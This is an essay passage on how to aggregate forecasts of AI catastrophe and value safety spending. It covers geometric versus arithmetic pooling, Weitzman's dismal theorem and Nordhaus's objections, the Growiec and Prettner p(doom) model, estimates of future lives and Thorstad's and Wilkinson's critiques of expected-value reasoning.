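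Often, though, both experts are partly right, and in those cases the geometric mean of odds has a good record. Ville Satopää and colleagues compared methods using 1,300 people's forecasts on 69 geopolitical questions, and the geometric mean clearly beat the arithmetic mean and the median. On 847 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, its average squared error was 0.116, against 0.122 for the arithmetic mean.

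The geometric mean of odds also makes better use of an informed forecaster who is nearly certain. Suppose an outsider says 10% and an insider says 0.1%. If the insider said 0.01% instead, the arithmetic mean would stay at about 5%, but the geometric mean would fall from 1% to 0.3%.

Defenders of the geometric mean of odds add that it gives the same result whether the group pools its forecasts before or after learning something new. Suppose new evidence triples the odds for both the 10% expert and the 1% expert. Their pooled odds triple too. The arithmetic mean lacks this property. Tripling the odds of the 5.5% average gives 14.9%, but averaging the experts' new probabilities gives 14.0%.

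*Average probabilities, not log odds* answers that evidence should also change how much we trust each expert. The expert who said 10% had considered this evidence more likely, so that expert deserves more weight once it arrives. With the weights adjusted by Bayes' rule, the arithmetic mean is also 14.9%.

The author also suspects that the geometric mean scored well because the forecasters were underconfident, so any method that pushed their answers toward 0% or 100% would have helped. A defender of the geometric mean tested this on Metaculus questions by pushing both averages toward the extremes by the amount that most improved their scores. The two averages then tied on squared error, and the geometric mean kept a small lead on the logarithmic score. This is weak evidence because the defender chose the size of the push after seeing the outcomes.

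No way of averaging forecasts is right for every group, as an example from Ord shows. Three players are dealt a jack, a queen and a king, one card each, and the highest card wins. The first two players look at their own cards, and each says the third has a 50% chance of winning. A player holding the king would have said 0%, so the third player must have it and will win. Yet every kind of average of the two forecasts gives 50%. The right way to combine forecasts depends on what each person knows and how much of that knowledge they share.

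Ord favors the arithmetic mean for calculating expected values. Suppose a prize is worth 500 and two experts put the chance of winning it at 10% and 0.1%. Its expected value is about 25 using the arithmetic mean and 5 using the geometric mean. If the second expert's estimate drops to one in a billion, the geometric mean brings the expected value close to zero, even though the first expert's estimate is still 10%.

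The arithmetic mean has the opposite weakness, because one high forecast can dominate it. If nine experts say 0.1% and one says 50%, the arithmetic mean is 5.1%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 0.2%. An analyst who thinks the dissenter has less than a one-in-ten chance of being right should give that person less weight and say so, rather than switch to the geometric mean, which reduces the dissenter's influence without explanation.

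The choice of mean should depend on why the forecasters disagree. The geometric mean of odds is a sensible default when they share a general picture but have different evidence, though even its defenders recommend the arithmetic mean when forecasters start from incompatible assumptions. Disagreement about AI catastrophe seems closer to a clash of assumptions, since four months of organized debate between superforecasters and experts changed few minds. An analyst who prefers the geometric mean can still use it to merge people's answers into one probability, then average arithmetically over the remaining uncertainty.

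Neither approach gives 1.6%. Hardly any of the 5,000 chains match what a respondent believes, so they don't represent 5,000 forecasters. The good record of geometric pooling comes from real people's forecasts, so it doesn't support pooling the chains.

### Learning which world we are in

Bates emphasizes what funders should do more than the headline result. If the risk is probably very low but may be very high, a plan for the average risk suits neither case. In a high-risk world, people might give up much of the economic benefit of advanced AI to stay in control. In a low-risk world, they could treat AI the way governments treat natural pandemics, with light rules and a massive response if something goes wrong. Bates argues that funders should pay for research into which world we live in, and thinks this could save trillions of dollars in unnecessary safeguards.

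We can use a simple model to test whether this advice depends on the 1.6%. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the risk is 0.6% and a 20% chance that it is 46%. The arithmetic mean is then 9.7% and the geometric mean of odds gives 1.6%, as in the simulation. Let the loss be 100 units, and let a safeguard remove the whole risk at some cost.

| Cost of the safeguard | Buy it at a risk of 9.7%? | Buy it at a risk of 1.6%? | Value of learning which world we are in |
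|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| 5 | Yes | No | 3.5 |
| 20 | No | No | 5.2 |
| 50 | No | No | 0 |

The last column uses the arithmetic mean. If the safeguard costs 5 units, a funder without further information should buy it. A funder who knew which world they were in would buy it only in the high-risk world, for an average cost of 1 unit, and would accept an average loss of 0.48 units in the other. The total is 1.48 units instead of 5, so the information is worth about 3.5 units.

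A funder who took 1.6% as the risk would skip the safeguard, expect to lose 1.6 units and value the same knowledge at only 0.1. The case for research therefore depends on the difference in risk between the two worlds, and it almost disappears if the funder uses only the 1.6% figure. Cheap safeguards are worth buying in both worlds, so they don't need this research. Bates likewise thinks that the most cost-effective measures are worth funding whether the risk is 1% or 10%.

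Real research would leave some uncertainty. If it identified the right world 80% of the time, it would be worth 1.2 units when deciding whether to buy the safeguard that costs 5. At 70%, it would be worth almost nothing, because even after a reassuring result, the expected loss without the safeguard would be about 5 units, roughly what the safeguard costs.

For research to help, the spread must also come from facts that someone can discover before the decision. One reader pointed out that a 10% risk could be an even chance of 9.9% or 10.1%, an even chance of 1% or 19%, or a 90% chance of 0.1% and a 10% chance of 99.1%. All three have the same mean, but research is nearly useless in the first case and could be very valuable in the last. A survey of opinions cannot show which description is right. Some of the spread may also depend on choices that people have not yet made, such as how many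 companies get to build advanced AI. Funders would then do better to influence those choices than to study them.

Bates suggests starting with the fifth step, whether people would fail to contain an AI that was trying to disempower them. In the simulation, this step did the most to separate low-risk chains from high-risk ones. The experts also differ most from the full group here, at 75.9% against 57.0%, and Bates says this accounts for almost all of the difference between their overall estimates. But putting the experts' figure into the full group's chain raises the product from 18.7% to 24.9%, only about 60% of the way to the experts' 29.6% on a logarithmic scale. The step is a reasonable place to start, but the experts are more worried about most of the other steps too.

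The plan for a low-risk world relies on responding after something goes wrong. That works for a pandemic because most people survive the first outbreak and can still act. With AI, it works only if early failures give warning and leave people able to respond, because the loss of power in Carlsmith's fifth step is permanent.

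## Deciding how bad the worst outcome can be

The calculations so far have capped the loss at 8 billion deaths. That cap is enough when an analyst counts only lives, but safety costs money, and a disaster may also leave survivors much poorer. To put deaths, money and living standards on one scale, economists convert them into consumption, meaning the goods and services people use, and then into utility, a measure of how much that consumption is worth to them. The usual utility formulas have no lower limit, so the loss can grow without end as consumption approaches zero, and the analyst has to choose a maximum.

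### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In 2009 Weitzman showed how an ordinary-looking forecast can make the expected value of safety infinite. His argument depends on marginal utility, the value of a little extra consumption. If C is future consumption as a fraction of today's and η is relative risk aversion, marginal utility is C^(−η) times its current level. With η = 2, people who have lost 99% of their consumption value an extra dollar 10,000 times as much as before.

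Now imagine an investment that delivers one unit of consumption in the future, whatever happens. Leaving aside discounting for time, it is worth the average of C^(−η) over all outcomes. Suppose first that the logarithm of C follows a normal distribution whose mean μ and standard deviation s are both known. The average is then finite:

E[C^(−η)] = exp(−ημ + η²s²/2).

With μ = 0, s = 0.5 and η = 2 it is 1.65, so uncertainty makes the sure unit worth 65% more.

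In practice, the analyst has to estimate s from a limited number of observations and allow for the chance that the true value is larger. Averaging the normal curve over the possible values of s produces a Student-t distribution, which looks much like a normal near the center but has power-law tails. The chance that ln C lies below −x now shrinks only like a power of x, while marginal utility at that point grows like exp(ηx). An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so average marginal utility is infinite.

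The table shows this for ten observations with an estimated s of 0.5, a known mean of zero and η = 2. The last column gives the minimum amount that losses of this size or worse add to the average.

| Loss of consumption | Chance of losing at least this much | Marginal utility there | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.7 in a million | 10,000 | 0.017 |
| 99.99% | 2.4 in a billion | 100 million | 0.24 |
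| 99.9999% | 4.5 in 100 billion | 1 trillion | 45 |

If the analyst knew that s was exactly 0.5, the chance of losing 99% would be about 2 in 10²⁰, and the product would keep shrinking with larger losses.

Weitzman proves the result for any finite number of observations and for many starting distributions besides the normal. More data pushes the infinity farther out but does not remove it. With a hundred observations and the same estimate of s, the product stays below 1 until consumption has fallen by a factor of more than 10⁷⁸, far below what anyone needs to survive. The theorem is therefore a practical problem only where evidence is scarce. Weitzman thought it might apply to half a dozen other threats, including "runaway computer systems", but considered climate change more worrying than the rest.

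### When the average is finite

A simpler version leaves out the statistics and starts from the tail itself. Suppose consumption falls below a fraction D of today's with probability

P(C < D) = kD^a,

where k is the chance of any catastrophe at all and a is the tail exponent. If consumption cannot fall below a floor f, catastrophes add

ka/(a − η) × (1 − f^(a−η))

to expected marginal utility. When a is greater than η, the second factor approaches 1 as the floor drops to zero, and the total settles at ka/(a − η). When a is smaller than η, the total grows without limit. It also does so, more slowly, when the two are equal. Expected marginal utility is therefore finite without a floor only if the tail exponent exceeds relative risk aversion.

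With a 1% chance of catastrophe (k = 0.01) and a risk aversion of 2, the formula gives these results.

| Floor, as a share of today's consumption | Added by catastrophes, a = 3 | Added by catastrophes, a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| 0.1% | 0.03 | 0.92 |
| 0.01% | 0.03 | 2.97 |
| None | 0.03 | Infinite |

With the thinner tail, the possibility of catastrophe makes a guaranteed unit of future consumption worth 3% more, whatever the floor. With the fatter tail, the unit is worth about a quarter more if the floor is 1% and about four times as much if it is 0.01%. Lowering the floor adds outcomes with a total probability of only 1 in 100,000, but it multiplies the catastrophe term by 11.

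These figures exclude outcomes below the floor. Weitzman instead counts them as if consumption were at the floor, which raises the figures from 0.27 to 0.37 and from 2.97 to 3.97.

The condition also depends on the kind of safety people are buying. A guaranteed unit of consumption is most valuable in the worst worlds, because it arrives there in full, but few safety measures work like that. Weitzman's later restatement, *Fat Tails and the Social Cost of Carbon* (2013), assumes that cutting emissions raises future consumption by the same percentage in every outcome. A ruined world then gains very little consumption, and the average stays finite as long as a exceeds η − 1.

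The same weaker condition applies to a measure that removes the risk entirely. With a = 1.5, a risk aversion of 2 and no floor, the sure unit has infinite value, but people would give up only about 2% of their consumption to eliminate the risk. AI safety work mostly aims to make a catastrophe less likely, so the relevant threshold at a risk aversion of 2 is a tail exponent of 1. Weitzman's Student-t meets neither condition, because its power law applies to the logarithm of consumption and its tail therefore falls more slowly than kD^a for any a.

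### Setting the floor from the value of a life

Weitzman's way of choosing a floor is to ask at what level of consumption life would be worth no more than death. The value of a statistical life helps to answer this, because it shows how much consumption people will trade for a lower risk of dying. If that value is v times a year's consumption and risk aversion is 2, the floor is

f = 1/(1 + v).

Weitzman uses a rough value of 100 for v, which puts the floor at about 1% of today's consumption. But the 100 comes from people's choices about small risks to themselves. Weitzman thinks the value of civilization must be much higher, so he also tries 1,000, which lowers the floor to 0.1%.

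With the same utility function, people would give up a share qv/(1 + qv) of their consumption to avoid a probability q of everyone dying. For a risk of 0.5%, that share rises from 33% when v is 100 to 83% when v is 1,000. No one has observed a choice that would settle which value is right, because people can't buy a small reduction in the risk to civilization the way they can buy a safer car.

A simpler calculation in Weitzman's 2011 article uses a statistical life worth $10 million and an income of $50,000 a year, so v, the ratio of the two, is 200. Avoiding a 1-in-20 chance of the "death of humanity" would then be worth ten years of income per person. Weitzman says this number has many serious flaws and offers it to illustrate how hard it is to find an upper bound. One flaw is that it leaves out the generations who would never be born.

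### Nordhaus's objections

Nordhaus, whose climate models were among those Weitzman was criticizing, thinks the theorem holds only under very special conditions. The first is that utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) imagines an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, they should pay even when the probability of a collision is 1 in 10^1,000,000. Societies accept tiny risks of ruin when preventing them costs too much, so the utility formula must be wrong near zero consumption.

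The second condition is a sufficiently fat tail in consumption itself. Nordhaus looked for one by measuring how far output per person fell over ten-year periods in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. For declines of more than about 15%, the tail exponent was 4.2. He concluded that with an exponent of 3, expected marginal utility would be infinite only if risk aversion were at least 4, which is more than economists usually find.

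That threshold should be 3, because Nordhaus's condition uses the exponent of the probability density, which is one lower than the exponent estimated from the data. The evidence is also weaker in the part of the tail that matters, declines of more than 70%. There the exponent drops to 2.4, with a standard error of 0.75, and the most extreme observations all come from Liberia. An exponent of 2.4 is enough for a risk aversion of 2 but not for 3, and estimates of risk aversion from financial settings run from 2 to 7. A country whose economy collapses can also still trade with the rest of the world and receive aid from it, but no country could provide that help if advanced AI ruined every economy at once.

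Nordhaus's best objection is that the theorem doesn't consider what a policy could change. If nobody could deflect the asteroids large enough to destroy civilization, the harm they would do would make no difference to how much people should spend on deflection. Similarly, in the example with a = 1.5, catastrophes add 2.97 when the floor is 0.01%, and 2.70 of that comes from outcomes in which people lose more than 99% of their consumption. An investment that yields no benefit in those outcomes is credited with only the other 0.27, wherever the analyst puts the floor. Someone who uses an extreme scenario to argue for AI safety spending should explain how the spending would change that scenario.

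Nordhaus suggests testing whether the tail matters for a given decision by extending the calculation step by step to rarer events. An engineer writing a building code might first plan for the earthquake that comes once in 100 years, then for those that come once in 1,000 and once in 10,000. If the safe distance from the fault levels off, the engineer can stop. The engineer lacks a best policy only if the distance keeps growing, as in the dismal theorem.

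### Weitzman's answer

Weitzman's 2011 article calls the infinity "a side show" and does not defend it. An analyst can always remove it by setting a floor, capping the loss or choosing a different utility function. The result is then a large finite number that depends on where the floor is, and nobody has good grounds for choosing a particular floor. By 2013 Weitzman called the infinite result "absurd" and presented the theorem as a warning against leaving out the tail.

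The table of floors supports Weitzman on this point. Every finite entry comes from a respectable calculation, but those in the last column differ by a factor of 11. Uncertainty about the tail doesn't cancel out either. At a floor of 0.01%, a policymaker who gives equal weight to the two tails in the table should use the average of 0.03 and 2.97, which is 1.5, or 50 times the figure for the thinner tail.

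The philosopher Corey Dethier thinks better data would not end the dispute. In *Methodologies of Uncertainty*, Dethier writes that Weitzman and Nordhaus agree that nobody knows how unlikely the worst climate outcomes are, but disagree about how to handle them. Nordhaus would leave them out of the model and let committees with wider expertise weigh them separately, while Weitzman would keep them in and give them a small probability.

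Leaving extinction caused by AI out of an expected-value calculation has the same effect as giving it a probability of exactly 0%. Nordhaus's approach is reasonable only if someone weighs the omitted risk afterwards. If the model's output goes straight into a decision, Weitzman's approach is better, because critics can at least see a small, debatable probability.

Dethier raises a further problem with acting on the tail of a single threat. Suppose AI has a 1% chance of destroying civilization this century, and something else has an independent 50% chance of doing so. Removing the AI risk then raises the chance of survival by half a percentage point instead of a full one. A pessimist about nuclear war or engineered diseases should therefore value AI safety less, unless safe AI would also reduce those other dangers.

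### When a thinner tail justifies more spending

If there is a limit on how bad an outcome can be, a fatter tail doesn't necessarily mean greater danger. The economist Robert Pindyck made this point in the same 2011 symposium as Weitzman's reply. Probabilities must add up to 1, so when two distributions agree at some point far out, the one with less probability beyond that point may have more before it. If the limit cuts off the most extreme outcomes, the moderately bad ones can determine which distribution implies the greater danger.

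Suppose two analysts agree that the chance of losing more than 90% of consumption is about 1 in 3,200. One uses a tail exponent of 1.5 with k = 0.01, as before. The other uses an exponent of 3, which requires k = 0.316 to give the same chance. The second analyst assumes a thinner tail but puts the chance of losing more than half of consumption at 4%, about 11 times the first analyst's 0.35%.

| Floor | Added by catastrophes, a = 1.5 | Added by catastrophes, a = 3 |
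|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.27 | 0.94 |
| 0.1% | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 0.01% | 2.97 | 0.95 |

With a floor of 1%, a sure unit of future consumption is worth more under the thinner tail, but with a floor of 0.01% it is worth more under the fatter one. The ranking can also reverse when the loss is measured in deaths. A forecaster who expects AI disasters to be frequent and moderately deadly may have more reason to spend on safety than one who expects them to be rare but sometimes kill everyone. Before comparing two tails, an analyst should check which outcomes have the same probability under both and at what point the loss stops growing.

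### Survivors who score worse than the dead

If the loss consists only of deaths, and each death has a fixed price, extinction is the worst possible outcome, so the expected loss is finite however fat the tail is. The American price of $10 million per death is too high for poorer countries, where people can't pay as much to reduce their own risks, but a lower price would still give a finite loss.

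That changes if survivors can be worse off than the dead. With a risk aversion of 2 and a floor of 1%, a person who consumes a fraction c of today's level has a utility of 100 − 1/c. Utility is 99 at today's level, and death counts as zero. If the formula continues below the floor, a survivor on 0.1% of today's consumption has a utility of −900. If an AI disaster killed nine people in ten and left the rest at that level, average utility would fall from 99 to −90. That loss is nearly twice as large as the loss from extinction, even though 800 million people would still be alive.

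In Weitzman's version no outcome can be worse than extinction, because anyone whose consumption falls to the floor dies and is assigned zero utility. That is sensible if consumption means food and shelter, since nobody can live on a thousandth of what an average person consumes. But economists also use low consumption to represent other kinds of harm, and people can survive torture or enslavement. For such harms, excluding outcomes worse than extinction is a moral judgement that few analysts state openly.

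The opposite mistake is to accept whatever value the formula gives those outcomes. Economists estimate risk aversion from decisions about investments, insurance and work, which provide very little evidence about extreme misery. The score of −900 comes entirely from extending a curve beyond that evidence, just as a fitted tail extends beyond the observed data.

It would be better to ask about such a life directly, for example by asking how many years of ordinary life someone would give up to avoid one year of it. If the answer is ten, each year a survivor lives counts as minus ten ordinary years. A disaster that killed 90% of people and left the rest in that condition for as long as they would otherwise have lived would then be twice as bad as extinction. The loss is still bounded, but the bound now depends on how many people survive, how long they live and how bad their worst year could be.

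### How Growiec and Prettner value doom

The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) apply these choices to AI in detail in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They consider AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people and eventually takes over the main decisions in society. If its goals match human welfare, the economy grows by perhaps 30% a year. If they don't, humanity goes extinct or permanently loses control, which the paper calls doom. Without a takeover, people remain safe and growth continues at 1.75%.

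Their utility function measures consumption C in multiples of subsistence, the least a person can live on:

u(C) = (1 − C^(1−η)) / (η − 1), or ln C when η = 1.

A person at subsistence and a dead person both have a utility of zero. Consumption never falls below subsistence, so no survivor can have lower utility than the dead, and the dismal theorem cannot apply. When η is above 1, utility also has an upper limit of 1/(η − 1).

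Growiec and Prettner then ask what risk of immediate extinction a planner acting for humanity would accept in return for the faster growth. If W₀ is total discounted utility without the takeover and W_A is the total if it goes well, the highest acceptable risk p satisfies

W₀ = (1 − p) × W_A.

With a discount rate of 3% a year, the answer is 45% when risk aversion is 1, 0.28% when it is 1.5, and about 1 in 87,000 when it is 2. They consider risk aversion above 1 realistic and conclude that people should build such AI only if it is almost completely safe.

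The steep drop comes mostly from where they set the subsistence level. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that level. If someone consumes $47,000 a year, this puts subsistence at $1 a year. With a risk aversion of 1.5, people today already have 99.5% of the utility that consumption could ever give them. Unlimited wealth could add only the remaining half a percent, so the planner will accept almost no risk to get it.

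A more realistic floor changes the answer. In the third column below, today's consumption is 100 times subsistence. The last column sets subsistence so that a year of life is worth six years' consumption, the ratio Jones takes from American estimates.

| Relative risk aversion | Acceptable risk, Growiec and Prettner | Acceptable risk, consumption 100 times subsistence | Acceptable risk, a year of life worth six years' consumption |
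|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 64% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 6.2% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 0.5% | 8% |

In Growiec and Prettner's own version, a year of life is worth 11 years' consumption when risk aversion is 1, about 430 when it is 1.5 and about 47,000 when it is 2. The last two values are far higher than those implied by what people pay for safety. At a risk aversion of 1.5, someone who thinks the risk of doom is 5% would reject the technology under Growiec and Prettner's floor but accept it under either of the other two floors. Changing the limit on the loss therefore reverses the decision, even though the shape of the tail stays the same.

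Their other main result is less sensitive to the floor. They ask what share of consumption people would give up each year, forever, to remove the risk from a takeover that will happen anyway. With a risk aversion of 1, people would give up 87.5% to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. If subsistence is set so that a year of life is worth six years' consumption, the figure is still 80%. For a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance fifty years later, the share ranges from 12% to 98%, depending on the growth and discount rates.

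Giving up 87.5% of consumption is a smaller sacrifice than it sounds, because the people making it live in an economy that grows by 30% a year and would be back at their original level in about seven years. The figures also assume that the payment removes the risk completely. They show that eliminating the risk would be worth a great deal, which is a reason to look for a way to do it, but they don't measure how much risk an extra dollar of safety research removes.

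The results also depend on treating every doom as equal to extinction. If half of all dooms left people powerless but living about as well as they would have without the takeover, the acceptable risk at a risk aversion of 1.5 would double to about 0.56%. If instead one doom in ten were a world of misery, scoring five times as far below zero as a good future scores above it, the acceptable risk would fall by a third, to 0.19%.

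The discount rate also limits the loss. With a rate of 3% a year and a risk aversion of 1.5, the planner would accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. Everything people would have enjoyed after that date makes up only 0.28% of the discounted total, so losing it for certain counts the same as a 0.28% chance of losing everything immediately.

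## Counting future generations

Weitzman's price for the "death of humanity" left out the generations who would never be born. Anyone who thinks lives count equally in every century has to include them, and they can easily outnumber the living. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, expects about 10³⁰ future lives, more than a billion billion times as many as have been lived so far. Most would be digital minds spread across other star systems. Even on very pessimistic assumptions about such expansion, Newberry's figure is about 10²⁸.

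Other estimates range far more widely. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, collects most of those below.

| Assumption | Proposed by | Future lives |
|---|---|---|
| Birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman | Geruso and Spears | 20 to 30 billion |
| 10 billion people on Earth for a million years | Greaves and MacAskill | 10¹⁴ |
| 1 billion people on Earth for a billion years | Bostrom | 10¹⁶ |
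| People fill the solar system | Greaves and MacAskill | 10²⁷ |
| People fill the Milky Way | Greaves and MacAskill | 10³⁶ |
| Civilization spreads through space, mostly as digital minds | Bostrom | 10⁵² |

An analyst who is unsure which of these estimates is right has to average them, and the largest one given any weight almost entirely determines the average. Suppose the analyst puts 90% on 30 billion lives, 9% on 10¹⁶, 0.99% on 10³⁰ and 0.01% on 10⁵². The last estimate contributes 10⁴⁸ expected lives and the next largest about 10²⁸. The first two have no visible effect, even though the analyst is 99% sure that one of them is right. To make the last estimate contribute only as much as the third, the analyst would have to lower its probability from 0.01% to 1 in 10²⁴. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish a probability that small from one a thousand times smaller.

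The blogger Bentham's Bulldog uses the same 0.01% in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025). With 10⁴⁸ expected lives at stake, lowering the risk of extinction by 1 in 10²⁰ saves 10²⁸ lives on average. The post also argues that 10⁵² is too low, because there may be a 1% chance of far more value. But this reasoning has no natural stopping point, since someone can always propose a larger future.

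The earlier example shows the effect on policy. In it, a $1 trillion measure halves the risk of extinction, and each life is valued at $10 million.

| Lives counted | Number | Lowest risk at which the measure is worth its cost |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 8 billion | 1 in 40,000 |
| The same, plus 30 billion future people | 38 billion | 1 in 190,000 |
| A billion years on Earth | 10¹⁶ | 1 in 50 billion |
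| Newberry's estimate | 10³⁰ | 1 in 5 × 10²⁴ |
| A 0.01% chance of 10⁵² | 10⁴⁸ | 1 in 5 × 10⁴² |

The $10 million price per life is based on what living people pay to protect themselves, so it may not apply to people who don't yet exist. That hardly matters in the last two rows, where the measure would be worth its cost at tiny risks even at a dollar a life. The public's two median estimates of the risk of extinction caused by AI are on opposite sides of the first threshold, but both are far above the third.

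### How later risks shorten the future

Thorstad's main objection is that the risk of extinction accumulates over a long future. For humanity to have even a 1-in-100-million chance of surviving Bostrom's billion years, the risk would have to average about 2 in a million per century. People who worry about extinction often put this century's risk near 20%.

Suppose the risk is r in every century and a century of human life is worth v. The expected value of the future is then

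V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If the risk of extinction stays at 20% per century, humanity survives an average of four more centuries. Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives then falls to 4 billion, and the estimate of 10³⁶ lives in the Milky Way falls to about 4 × 10²⁵, even assuming the galaxy is full from the start.

Thorstad's companion paper, *High risk, low reward*, uses this model to value a reduction in this century's risk alone. Surviving the century is worth v/r, including the value of the century itself and everything after it. Removing all of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by r, so it is worth r × v/r = v, or one century of human life, regardless of how high the risk was. If a century holds 10 billion lives and the risk is 20%, removing the risk is worth 10 billion lives. That is only about six times the 1.6 billion lives an analyst would get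 by counting just the 8 billion people now alive.

These corrections can change a recommendation. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated that spending $250 billion to cut biological risks by 1% would cost at most $5 per year of life saved, in the most favorable of their three models. Thorstad assumes a total extinction risk of 20% per century and a benefit limited to this century, and gets $250 to $1,000. The best global health charities can save a year of life for roughly $100, which is more than the first estimate but less than Thorstad's.

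The usual solution is to assume that we live in a "time of perils", after which the risk drops and stays low. The table, from *High risk, low reward*, shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, measured in centuries of human life. If the risk stayed at 20% per century forever, the value would be 0.1.

| Centuries of 20% risk | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
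|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The value is very high only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is tiny. Thorstad doubts both, because future technology will probably be more destructive than today's, but sets aside the argument that AI itself could end the danger. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that humanity faces the danger from superintelligence once, during the transition, rather than afresh each century. If humanity survives, a benign superintelligence might neutralize the other threats, though it would have to do so permanently. This is a reasonable point about AI, but it makes the case for funding safety depend on AI being able to make civilization almost indestructible, as well as on AI being dangerous.

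### Whether a 1% chance is enough

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues that the time of perils needn't be likely for the stakes to be high. If an analyst assigns 99% probability to a permanent 20% risk and 1% to the scenario in the top right-hand cell of the table, the average is 1.7 centuries, and 94% of that average comes from the 1% scenario. To rule out high stakes, a critic would have to show that the optimistic scenario is extremely unlikely.

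In *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), a post on his blog Reflective Altruism, Thorstad calls this the "nontrivial probability gambit" and objects that the 1% needs evidence too. The optimistic scenario combines several strong claims, namely that the risk is high now, will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and will then stay low for perhaps a billion years. Most detailed stories about the distant future must have tiny probabilities, because they exclude one another. Chappell replied that Thorstad cannot treat a negligible probability as the default either, and that people may reasonably start from different views of what is plausible.

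Thorstad also points out that each appeal to "just 1%" divides the stakes by a hundred. A dozen such appeals would reduce Newberry's estimate of 10³⁰ lives to a million, but Bostrom's 10⁵² only to 10²⁸. The objection therefore works well against moderate estimates but badly against the most extreme ones, which have the least evidence behind them.

A more serious difficulty is that we don't know the direction of the effect. Suppose a safety measure raises humanity's chance of survival by 3 in 10²⁰ through one route and lowers it by 2 in 10²⁰ through another, perhaps by giving developers false confidence. If survival gives humanity a 0.01% chance of a future with 10⁵² good lives, the measure saves 10²⁸ lives on average. If the two numbers are swapped, it loses 10²⁸. Nobody can estimate either number well enough to know which is larger.

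### A future with no expected value

Weitzman's dismal theorem produced an infinite expected value. *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (Wilkinson, 2026) argues that the expected value of humanity's future may not exist, because the probability distribution over that future's value has fat tails in both directions.

The standard example of such a distribution is the Cauchy, whose density is

p(v) = 1 / (π(1 + v²)).

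The standard Cauchy distribution looks like a bell curve centered on zero, but each tail is a power law with exponent 1. The positive values up to a limit M contribute ln(1 + M²)/(2π) to the mean, which grows without bound as M rises. The negative values contribute the same amount with a minus sign, so the mean is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. Cutting the distribution off at −M and M gives a mean of zero, but cutting it off at −M and 2M gives a mean that approaches 0.22 as M rises. More data would not help, because the average of a million draws is exactly as spread out as a single draw.

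The Pasadena game, which Nover and Hájek devised in 2004, has the same defect. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss n, the payoff is 2ⁿ/n, as a gain when n is odd and a loss when n is even. Multiplying each payoff by its probability of 1/2ⁿ gives

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

The terms add up to 0.69 in this order. Taking two positive terms for each negative one gives 1.04. Other orders can give any total, and nothing about the game makes one order correct.

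Wilkinson takes these games seriously because of a model of the distant future. In the model, life spreads into isolated clusters, perhaps in galaxies so far apart that no disaster can spread between them. Each cluster may die out or found new ones, and founding is at least as likely as dying out. The size of the total value is proportional to the clusters' combined lifespan, but the value may be negative, since the future could be one of immense misery. When founding and dying out are equally likely, the chance that the total exceeds x falls only as fast as 1/√x, a tail exponent of ½ in both the positive and negative tails.

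The model is speculative, but any nonzero chance that it is right leaves the whole calculation without an expected value. This is a serious problem for moral views that are impartial (a life counts the same whenever it occurs), additive (an outcome is better if the total value of the lives in it is higher) and risk-neutral (only the expected total matters). On such a view, saving a child's life is not better than doing nothing, and two identical breakfasts are not equally good, because none of these options has an expected value to compare.

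Wilkinson accepts that growth may have to end, or that some disaster could strike every cluster at once, but thinks we don't know either. A small chance that growth can go on forever and that no disaster could strike every cluster is enough for the argument. Capping the future's size, for example at the number of lives the reachable universe can support, makes the expected value finite. But with an exponent of ½, the expected value grows with the square root of the cap. If good futures are somewhat likelier than bad ones, raising the cap from 10³⁶ to 10⁵² lives multiplies it by 100 million.

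Wilkinson prefers to fix this by cutting the same small probability off each end of the distribution, averaging what is left, and letting the cut shrink to zero. For the Cauchy distribution, this gives the intuitive answer of zero. A version that compares two options directly can also rank saving a child above doing nothing. But its rankings are not fully consistent, because combining two options with the same third one can change which of them is better. It also implies that if the future is more likely to be good than bad, any increase in the chance of reaching it is worth more than saving any finite number of people today.

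### Bounding the value or ignoring the chance

The alternative is to make extreme outcomes count for less, but Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, prove that this also has unwelcome consequences. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only 99.9% of the time, then for one that gives 100 years but has 99.9% of the previous ticket's chance of working, and so on. Each trade looks excellent. After 50,000 trades, the ticket gives 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than a 1-in-10²¹ chance of working.

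Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it implies that every trade is worth making, since any certain benefit is then worth giving up for a large enough one, however tiny the chance of getting it. Expected value theory with no upper limit on value is reckless in this sense. A theory is timid if it implies that at least one trade is not worth making, because at some point even an arbitrarily large gain does not justify a slight drop in probability. The only other possibility is that each ticket is better than the last but the final one is not better than the first.

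Setting an upper limit on value is a form of timidity. Suppose a future with N good lives has a value of N/(N + 10¹²), which can never exceed 1. In the earlier mixture of four scenarios, the 0.01% chance of 10⁵² lives then contributes less than 0.1% of the expected value, and the 9% chance of 10¹⁶ lives contributes about 71%. However, this formula makes the value of what we do now depend on lives we cannot affect. Adding 8 billion lives to an empty universe is worth about a million times as much as adding them to one that already holds 10¹⁵. A limit on how bad things can get is even harder to accept, because another year of agony doesn't seem to matter less when many others have suffered.

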